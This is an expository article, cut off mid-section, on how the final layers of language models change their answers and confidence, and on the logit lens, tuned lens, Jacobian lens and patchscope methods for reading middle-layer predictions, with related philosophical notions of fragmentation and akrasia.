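# How the last layers of a language model change its answers and its confidence

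## How a model produces its output, and two accounts of its last layers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer revises a set of vectors, and after the last layer the model converts one of these vectors into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers who have a model's weights can stop this process at a middle layer and look for an answer there. They often find the answer the model goes on to give, but sometimes they find a different answer, or the same answer at a different level of confidence. Most of what they have learned about the layers from there to the output comes from models of up to about 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers cannot inspect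 the strongest commercial models in this way.

Letter counting is a simple example. The prompt "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" should continue with 3. Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, answers most prompts of this kind with 1, regardless of the word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the count from the model's internal vectors. At the last token of the word, the classifiers recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and tracked the gap in probability between the digit it gave and the correct one. This gap grew at the very end of the network, where the block of neurons in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer about 9, and the last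 block of neurons about 8.

These figures are averages, so they don't show what happened on any single prompt. The classifiers were also less accurate, below 80 percent, at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. And the gap can widen even if the right digit was never the model's top choice. Still, the case raises a question common to all research on this topic: had the model already reached the right count before its last layers spoiled it, or had it not yet reached any answer?

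### From the residual stream to a probability

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, layer ℓ makes two additions:

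$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term comes from several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. It then uses these weights to average vectors it computes from the hidden states at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions.

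The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed output direction to the stream in proportion to its activation.

Applying the two equations layer by layer shows that the last hidden state equals the embedding plus everything that the heads and neurons in all layers have added. "Late layers" means roughly the last quarter of the layers, which is about the last eight in a 32-layer model.

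Three operations turn the last hidden state into probabilities. The final normalization rescales the vector. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the formula for LayerNorm, the version in older models such as GPT-2: subtract the mean of the entries, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned weight and offset to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix then maps the rescaled vector to one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. In GPT-2 Small this step goes from 768 numbers to 50,257. The softmax function finally turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

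$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model outputs the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding matrix is linear, one can divide the contest between two tokens among the components that contributed to it. Write $c_k$ for the vector that component $k$ added, $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to tokens $a$ and $b$ (with the learned weights of the normalization multiplied in), and $s$ for the number by which the final normalization divides. Leaving aside mean subtraction and learned offsets, the lead of $a$ over $b$ is

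$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{s}\sum_k (u_a - u_b)\cdot c_k$$

The logit lens applies the same formula to the sum up to a middle layer, which gives a reading at that layer. If the reading favours 3 and the output favours 1, the later components together must have pushed harder towards 1 than the earlier ones pushed towards 3. This is true whether the later components corrupted a finished answer or completed an unfinished one, so we can't tell which happened just from a change of answer between a middle layer and the output.

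The divisor $s$ affects the model's confidence. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving all three logits changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 but keeps their order. A component can therefore lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. It does this by making the last hidden state longer in directions that have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. This increases $s$, so the normalization shrinks everything else in the hidden state. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way, called entropy neurons.

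### Measuring confidence, and intervening on the model

Entropy measures how widely the output probabilities spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example above, halving the logits raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02, against a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. High entropy usually means low confidence, but a model can have high confidence in an answer and still divide its probability among several ways of starting the sentence.

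Calibration is a relation between confidence and success over many answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

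$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give 60 of its 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.6. If 45 of the first group (75 percent) and 24 of the second (60 percent) are right, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A well-known limitation of this measure is that a model can score zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.69, their overall accuracy. A late-layer adjustment can therefore improve calibration without adding any information about which answers are right.

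Three techniques recur in the experiments. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the correct answer, from hidden states. In ablation, researchers switch off a component, or fix its output at its average value, to see what changes. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another to test what that state causes.

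### The output subsystem and the unfinished computation

On the output subsystem account, the model has an answer and a degree of confidence in it by some middle layer. The late layers are a separate stage that turns these into a token but distorts them, perhaps by favouring common words or a habitual answer. If this account is right, researchers should get better answers or more accurate confidence by reading the model at an earlier layer or removing the distorting components.

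On the unfinished computation account, middle-layer readings are partial results and the late layers finish the computation, so there is no earlier verdict for those layers to distort. Some partial results will happen to be right where the final result is wrong, just as a running total can pass through the correct figure before ending on an incorrect one.

The output subsystem account claims that the model reaches its verdict early, that the late stage is separable from what precedes it, and that the late stage does harm. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a late stage could be separable but useful, or harmful but inseparable from the rest of the computation.

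One can divide a stack of layers anywhere and call the two parts stages, so "separable" needs a stricter definition. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers one with its idea of near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between the parts are weak, though not negligible, so that each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), this would mean that the late layers depend on the middle ones through a few summary quantities, such as which token leads and by how much. If the late layers instead use the full detail of the hidden state, they are not a separable stage by this standard.

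Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) adds a second standard, encapsulation, which means that a module works without access to most of the information in the rest of the mind. His usual example was a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, an encapsulated late stage would apply its adjustment regardless of what the model had computed about the question. Fodor was writing about perception and language comprehension, not output, but the term is useful here because it makes a vague claim, such as that the last layers are a "subsystem", specific enough to test.

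### Five tests

The two accounts predict different results on five questions.

| Question | Result that favours an output subsystem | Result that favours an unfinished computation |
|---|---|---|
| Use: does the middle-layer state drive behaviour? | Patching the state into another run carries its answer along | A probe can decode the answer, but patching the state changes little |
| Removal: can the late stage go without harm to the rest? | Answers survive or improve | Answers that depended on late work fail |
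| Content: does the late stage do the same thing whatever the content? | One fixed adjustment covers all kinds of prompts | The change depends on what the prompt asks |
| Direction: does the late stage on balance move away from the truth? | It spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones | It repairs more than it spoils |
| Information: does the late stage bring in what the middle state lacked? | The output follows from the middle state and a fixed adjustment | Late layers add facts, context or instructions |

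Use and Information bear on whether a verdict exists early. Removal and Content bear on separability, and Direction on harm.

A probe that recovers the right answer shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that anything later in the model depends on it. The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains from the information that shapes which conclusions it keeps, and both from the information its assessment of itself can draw on. Even at the last layer, a model can contain information that does not shape its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the right answer in 73.9 percent of the trials that the model got wrong in one condition, 37 times the rate of chance. No layers remained to distort the information, but it was in a form that the unembedding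 matrix did not convert into the right token. So when a probe finds the right answer and the model still outputs a wrong one, as in the letter-counting case, the late layers need not have distorted it.

Patching, which copies a model's internal states from one prompt into another, gives stronger evidence. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, built 278 pairs of prompts in which a small change, such as a negation, reverses the right answer. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the middle layers temporarily leaned towards the wrong answer, but the output was nearly always right. When Deng copied the middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, they pushed the model towards the wrong token. This shows that the lean can affect the output, and isn't just detectable by a classifier. In Llama models, the logit lens showed a lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer, but the transplanted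 states produced a lean of only 0.023.

Even a successful transplant does not prove that the middle-layer state is a verdict. The neutral prompt lacks whatever the late layers would have used from the original prompt, so the experiment shows only what answer the state produces when nothing corrects it, and a partial result would also produce an answer. The evidence would be stronger if the same state also controlled other behaviour, such as whether the model declines to answer.

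**Removal.** The average effect of removing layers can hide a large effect on a minority of items. When Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15 percent of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. The answers that changed were mostly on items where the middle layers leaned strongly toward the wrong answer and the late layers supplied the right one. On a second task, which asks who did what to whom, removal changed 29.3 percent of the answers in the third of items with the strongest lean, against 3.4 percent in the third with the weakest.

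Redundancy between layers also makes deletion experiments hard to interpret. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports experiments that deleted one layer at a time from a model that answers questions about sound clips. Over 40 clips, deleting any single interior layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 points, while deleting the entry layer lowered it by 65. If nearly every layer is dispensable on its own, we learn little about late layers in particular when deleting one does no harm. A harmful deletion can also mislead. On one clip that the researchers examined closely, only deleting layer 47 stopped the model from producing a valid answer, but the concept behind the answer still appeared inside the network. The model may have lost the ability to write the answer down. A fair test therefore removes the whole late stage at once, keeps the final normalization and unembedding, and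 scores answers in a way that does not depend on their format.

Qwen2.5-3B's habit of answering 1 is what an encapsulated stage would produce, since it hardly varies with the word in the prompt. But the habit is within a single task, and the account needs an adjustment that recurs across tasks. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the option letters of multiple-choice questions at every layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which the model's eventual choice rose most steeply in the ranking. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 25 on all four question sets; in Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 18 on three of them and layer 23 on the graduate-level set. A consistent layer does not establish a recurring adjustment, because the layer could still change the ranking differently for each question.

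An operation can also be general even if the size of its effect varies. A mechanism that divides all logits by some factor is the same mechanism whether the factor is 1.1 or 2, and it may well set the factor according to the prompt. For this test, an operation is general if one rule with few inputs predicts the change across unrelated content.

**Direction.** Here there is an exact accounting identity. Call a case an override if the middle-layer reading is right and the output wrong, and a late correction if the reading is wrong and the output right. Then

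$$\text{accuracy of output} - \text{accuracy of middle reading} = \text{rate of late corrections} - \text{rate of overrides}$$

A study that looks only at wrong outputs misses every case in which the late layers corrected the answer. This limit applies to the layer-by-layer figures for letter counting, which Datta and colleagues computed over prompts the model got wrong. The figures show that late layers can work against the right answer, but not how often they help.

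Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal scored all questions, 100 for each model and question set. Between the layer where the choice took shape and the output, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 63 to 80 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. By the identity, late corrections outnumbered overrides by 17 per 100 questions. On the graduate-level set, the same model's accuracy fell from 41 to 32 percent. Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed on any of the four sets. With samples of 100, differences of two or three points are not meaningful, and even the nine-point fall should be retested, but most of the sizeable changes were gains. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. It counts how often each layer turns a wrong prediction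 right and a right one wrong, and in the later layers corrections are more common.

Always using the middle-layer answer, the simplest remedy, would not work because late layers correct some answers and spoil others. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text often abandon a correct reading of the image late in the network when the text contradicts it. Abrupt late shifts also occurred when the models answered correctly, and success was associated with the direction of the shift. Most errors can also arise earlier. In 73 clips on which the audio model settled on a wrong concept, 84.9 percent of the wrong answers had formed before the output layer, and more than half had formed in the first fifth of the network.

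**Information.** In information theory, a fixed function cannot add information about its input, so whatever a late MLP computes about the prompt from a hidden state was already implicit in that state. But attention heads in late layers can bring in information from other positions, and MLPs, which Barez and colleagues describe as often retrieving facts, can supply knowledge stored in their weights during training. A result can also be new in a practical sense, if the middle state contained what was needed to compute the answer but no simple method of reading that state could have produced it.

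For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to say a certain word by tracking that word's probability through a 28-layer model. Up to layer 21, the probability stayed near zero, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction and whether or not the model went on to obey it. The cases differed only in the last six layers. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but when it disobeyed, the probability kept rising. If the instruction takes effect in those last layers, a reading at layer 20 shows the computation before it has taken the whole prompt into account.

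The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model uses later may not appear among the lens's top tokens. The multiple-choice results have the same weakness. Before the decisive layer, accuracy measured with the lens was close to 25 percent, the rate of guessing among four options, but the lens tracked only the option letters. A model could have settled on the content of an answer without yet matching it to a letter. To show that late layers add new information, an experiment has to block the source of that information, for instance by cutting late attention to the instruction, and show that the output changes.

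### Pathways that compete until the end

Both accounts assume a single line of computation that is either finished or unfinished at the middle layers, but there may be several. One set of heads and neurons could support the right answer while another supports a plausible wrong one. Both would add to the same stream, and the outcome would stay undecided until the last contribution was added. Datta and colleagues interpret their results as such a competition, in which right and wrong candidates coexist and later components reweight them.

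*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It examines 200 questions in which the correct option was shorter than the three wrong ones. Each option started at a probability of 0.25. In the 144 cases where the model chose a long option, layers 20 to 28 raised the probability of each long option to 0.31 on average and lowered that of the correct one to 0.10. The paper describes the late layers as resolving a conflict between visual evidence and language bias. The probabilities alone do not prove that two pathways exist, since a single computation that favoured long options in the late layers would produce the same pattern.

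Interventions could test whether pathways compete. If they do, ablating the components behind one candidate should raise the other without further repair, and it should be possible to patch the support for each candidate separately. On the five tests, competition would produce a middle-layer state that partly drives behaviour, removals that help on some prompts and hurt on others, and no consistent shift toward or away from the truth. Such mixed results are common in the work above. They are evidence against a pure output subsystem, but not necessarily for a single unfinished computation.

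### What it takes to have two verdicts

A model that contains the right answer but gives the wrong one can seem to have a divided mind. Philosophers have two precise versions of that description. To support either one, the evidence would have to show that the model meets its conditions.

The first account is fragmentation. David Lewis described in 1982 how he had believed that a certain street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he used different ones on different occasions and never put them together. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the idea exact with tables that list what information a person can access in each choice situation. In one of their examples, Jack immediately answers that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked how he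 knows her, but can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. They credit Andy Egan (2008) with suggesting that creatures with quick and fallible perception may need fragmentation. Elga and Rayo don't intend their tables as a claim about mental architecture, and the rows need not correspond to modules, so a fragmented model would not need a separate output subsystem.

The analogy between Jack and the probed model fails because Jack acts in response to both of his questions. A probe is a researcher's instrument, and its success is not something the model does. For the letter-counting model to be fragmented, the count in its hidden states would have to guide its behaviour in some other situation, such as when it is prompted to list the letters one by one.

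The second version, epistemic akrasia, is believing something against one's own assessment of the evidence. In a case from Sophie Horowitz (2014), a detective works through the night and correctly concludes that a certain suspect is the thief. His partner then tells him that his late-night reasoning is nearly always sloppy. If the detective accepts that his evidence probably does not support the conclusion but still believes it, he is akratic. Horowitz holds that this is generally irrational, while Christensen (2022), in *Epistemic Akrasia*, argues that it is sometimes rational. The two versions can be rival descriptions of the same case. Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, proposes that apparent akrasia can be explained by evidence that is available for one task but not for another.

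Akrasia requires one attitude to be about the other, so a disagreement between two answers is not enough. If a middle layer favours 3 and the output is 1, both are answers to a question about letters, and neither is an assessment of the other. A closer match would be a model that keeps an answer while an internal state representing its own reliability marks that answer as doubtful. Agolli asks for evidence from two tests before anyone applies the word. Changing the signal behind the conclusion should alter whether the agent keeps the conclusion but not its self-assessment. Changing the grounds of the self-assessment should alter the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps the conclusion. Agolli thinks existing experiments make this combination plausible for language models but don't show that any current system has it.

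Fragmentation and akrasia both require holding two verdicts at the same time. Lewis held his beliefs about the street and the railway all along, and the detective holds both his conclusion and his doubt. A partial result isn't held as a verdict. If someone adding five numbers has a running total of 12 after the third, nobody would say that part of them believes the sum is 12. If middle-layer readings are like that running total, a model whose reading differs from its output is neither fragmented nor akratic.

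The architecture allows a middle-layer state to keep affecting the model's output after the last layers have overridden it. The hidden state at a given position remains available after the model has produced its token, because attention heads in the next layer can read it from every later position. Suppose a model gives an answer that differs from the one its middle-layer state indicated, and a few tokens later states how sure it is. An experimenter could alter only what those later positions receive from that middle-layer state. The answer can't change, because it has already been produced. If the stated confidence changes, the state was still having an effect after the model had given a different answer, which would be some reason to call it a second verdict.

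## Methods for reading a prediction from a middle layer

A middle layer passes a vector of several thousand numbers to the next layer. Comparing the middle layer's prediction with the model's output requires a rule for turning that vector into tokens. Different rules can give different tokens for the same vector, so an apparent disagreement between a middle layer and the output sometimes comes from the rule. The four best-known methods differ in how they handle the remaining layers. The logit lens skips them. The tuned lens replaces them with a linear map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with a linear map computed from their average effect. Patchscopes keep the layers but run them on a different prompt.

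### The logit lens

Write $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and norm for the final normalization. The model's logits are then

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Bigr)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The method comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Applying the output matrix to the middle layers produced sensible words, and the predicted distributions moved gradually towards the final one.

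The lens relies on the direction for "plasma" being the same at layer 20 as at the last layer. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As the post points out, a model could rotate its hidden states arbitrarily at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the lens would then produce gibberish. There are two reasons to expect the directions to stay roughly the same. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is easiest for a layer to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

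Even on GPT-2, the lens misses some information the model has. Given a text that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", the model correctly continues with "plasma", but the lens ranks that word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word to copy it, but at the position where it makes the prediction, the lens does not show that record as a prediction until very late.

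The logit lens fails on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample passage. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token, which the model had just read. Treating such readings as answers would lead to the mistaken conclusion that these models change their first answer on almost every token.

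A subtler problem is bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each vocabulary token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's real output, and compared the two averages with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's average distribution and $q$ is the lens's. The divergence is zero if the two are the same. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that a token's probability under the lens is about a sixteenth of its probability under the model, on a geometric average weighted by $p$. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits.

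Lens bias matters for any claim that late layers spoil a right answer. Suppose the lens at layer 20 scores the digit 3 above the digit 1 by the same amount on every letter-counting prompt. Its reading will then be correct whenever the right count is 3. One can rule this out by using prompts with different right answers and checking whether the reading changes with them. Belrose and colleagues also object to treating a sequence of lens readings as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence, because the readings move in predictable directions and a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't.

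Confidence is harder to read with the lens than content is, because the lens normalizes a middle hidden state by that state's own size rather than by the size of the final hidden state. A rise in confidence between layer 20 and the output may therefore reflect only a change in how much of the state lies in directions that have almost no effect on the output of the unembedding matrix.

### The tuned lens

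Belrose and colleagues' own method adds a correction for each layer before it applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average. The logit lens sets this to zero, which is arbitrary because the model's output may depend on later layers always adding something. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates between the coordinates of different layers. This is needed because the pattern of variation in hidden states changes from layer to layer, often sharply at the end, and because a few dimensions with very large values appear only at some layers.

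Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction, with the model frozen. The target is the model's output, even when it is wrong, because a lens trained on correct answers could learn information about the task that the model hasn't learned. Probes trained to predict correctness carry this risk. Training the lens for all layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

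On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether it relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model, so the lens isn't relying on features that the model doesn't use.

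It can still hide a disagreement, because its training rewards agreement with the output. If the reader could be any function at all, the one with the lowest average divergence would be

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\text{final}} \mid h_\ell = h\,]$$

The ideal reader predicts the model's average output across all cases where the hidden state looks like $h$. If the states at layer 20 favour the right count but the late layers replace it with 1 nine times out of ten, the ideal reader would already put about 90 percent on 1 at layer 20. Its predictions would then not show that the late layers changed the answer.

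A real tuned lens is less powerful than this. It is only a linear map plus a constant, and its training text contains few letter-counting prompts, so it probably wouldn't learn that habit. It would learn adjustments that the late layers make all the time, such as a constant push towards common tokens or a general reduction in confidence. The output subsystem account predicts these same adjustments, so if a tuned lens shows no change in confidence across the late layers, the lens may have already applied the change.

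Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give evidence of this from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of their prompts has the answer "red", with the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58 percent, then "Mars" and then "red". In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, so it was predicting typical output almost regardless of the input.

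The tuned lens can hide some disagreements between the middle layers and the output, but not all of them. When Belrose and colleagues used it on three small models given prompts containing wrong examples, they still got better answers from the middle layers than from the output. A disagreement that appears with the tuned lens is therefore stronger evidence than one that appears only with the logit lens. Finding no disagreement with the tuned lens is much less informative.

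### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the missing layers with a map that they calculate instead of training. They ask how the last hidden state would change if one nudged the middle one slightly. The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives in which each entry gives the change in one number of the last state per small change in one number of the middle state. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts, over all positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

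$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens. The researchers used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, though as few as ten were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps. They stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. They suggest that the last layer specializes in calibrating next-token predictions and contains less meaning.

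Averaging the Jacobian over contexts is meant to separate what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to output from its effect in one context. A nudge along the "Mars" direction might make "red" more likely in one prompt and "orbit" more likely in another, but in both the model becomes more likely to mention Mars at some point. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation of how this method differs from the tuned lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tuned lens is a trained map, so it captures whatever tends to accompany a representation of basketball by the final layer, including information that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small nudge, which is not enough to set off that further processing, so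 it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

A constant vector that late layers add to every hidden state has a derivative of zero, so it never enters $J_\ell$, while the tuned lens learns it as part of $b_\ell$. The Jacobian lens can therefore show a state as it was before late layers added that vector. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to the output. Of the three lenses, it agreed least with the model's next-token predictions through most of the network, but it was best at recovering known intermediate steps on all six kinds of prompt that the researchers tried.

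#### Swap experiments

Each token has its own direction at each layer, its J-lens vector, which is the row of $W_U J_\ell$ for that token. To test whether these directions matter to the model, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the hidden state. Put the vectors for the source and target tokens side by side in a matrix $V$, and let $V^\dagger$ be its pseudoinverse, which recovers how much of each vector the state contains. The swap is

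$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything in the hidden state outside those two directions stays the same.

To answer one prompt, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens output at middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, its top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, swaps like this made the matching new answer the top one in 54 percent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

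Such a swap could succeed because the "spider" vector already contains a bit of "8", in which case the researchers would have swapped the answer rather than the step before it. To check this, they also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

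A second control starts from directions found without the lens. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that imply it, then split the resulting direction into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When the researchers also held the lens directions fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6 percent. The lens therefore misses most of what a hidden state contains, but on these tasks the part it captures had most of the effect on the answer.

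How often swaps succeed depends heavily on the concept. In a test that swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use this lens to study letter counting. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them don't match those of the number tokens.

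#### Replications and limits

Nanda and two collaborators repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens built from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda says may be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model. For two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

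An informal replication on GPT-2 failed. In the small version (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version (355 million), it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. Fitting it on more text didn't help. This counts less against the Jacobian lens because next-token agreement is also its weakest measure on Claude, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models. However, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, which should have been its strength. The replication did not include swaps or hidden intermediate steps, so the main claim remains untested on models of this size.

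Results on other open models are more favourable. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens picks out directions whose influence grows across layers and persists across tokens and contexts, and that it does so better than other linear methods. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the signal comes from a small share of position pairs and proposes filtering out the rest as noise. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to models that take images as well as text, and were able to redirect answers to multi-step reasoning questions. They also found a bias like the one in the logit lens. In hidden states that represent images, the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for different pictures, and the object's name appeared only after the researchers subtracted an average state.

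All these lenses can only give readings in single tokens. In Qwen3-VL's tokenizer, "bicycle" is one token after a space and two without it, so whether a concept has a direction can depend on spacing. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" near the top would look much the same whether the model was representing a spider's eight legs or eight spiders.

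### Patchscopes

A linear map may be too simple to translate a hidden state into words. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, give the job to the model itself. They are a form of activation patching: the researcher copies a saved hidden state into a neutral prompt, at a chosen layer and position, and the model continues from there. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the reading is

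$$e(h_\ell^t) = f_\theta\bigl(p_{[h_{\ell^*}^{t^*} \leftarrow h_\ell^t]}\bigr)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $p$ the neutral prompt, and $\ell^*$ and $t^*$ the layer and position that receive the state. A typical prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the saved state in place of the question mark. The examples set up a pattern of repetition, so the model should name whatever the state represents. With a different prompt, one can ask for more. A saved state for "United Kingdom" in a prompt about largest cities should produce "London".

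In this second example, "London" may not have been in the saved state, because the model can retrieve it in the layers that follow the transplant. The earlier the receiving layer, the more computation the model can still do. A patchscope's output may therefore include information that the saved state did not contain.

Inserting a hidden state into another prompt may also reveal less than the state contains. The model never encountered such insertions during training, and Barez and colleagues note that they can push its activations outside their normal range and distort or lose information. One response is to train a model specifically to answer questions about hidden states. However, recent studies have found that these trained models commonly fail by reconstructing the original prompt from the hidden state and working out the answer themselves.

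The main drawback of a patchscope for studying late layers is that the transplanted state still passes through them. If the late layers of Qwen2.5-3B push every count towards 1, they will do so in the neutral prompt too, and the patchscope will return 1 even if the saved state favoured 3. The transplant does remove the original context, so it is better suited to testing whether the answer depended on information that late attention heads retrieved from the prompt. It is also a useful check on the lenses, as in Deng's experiments, where the logit lens greatly overstated an effect in Llama models.

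### What a reading establishes

These methods support claims of different strength.

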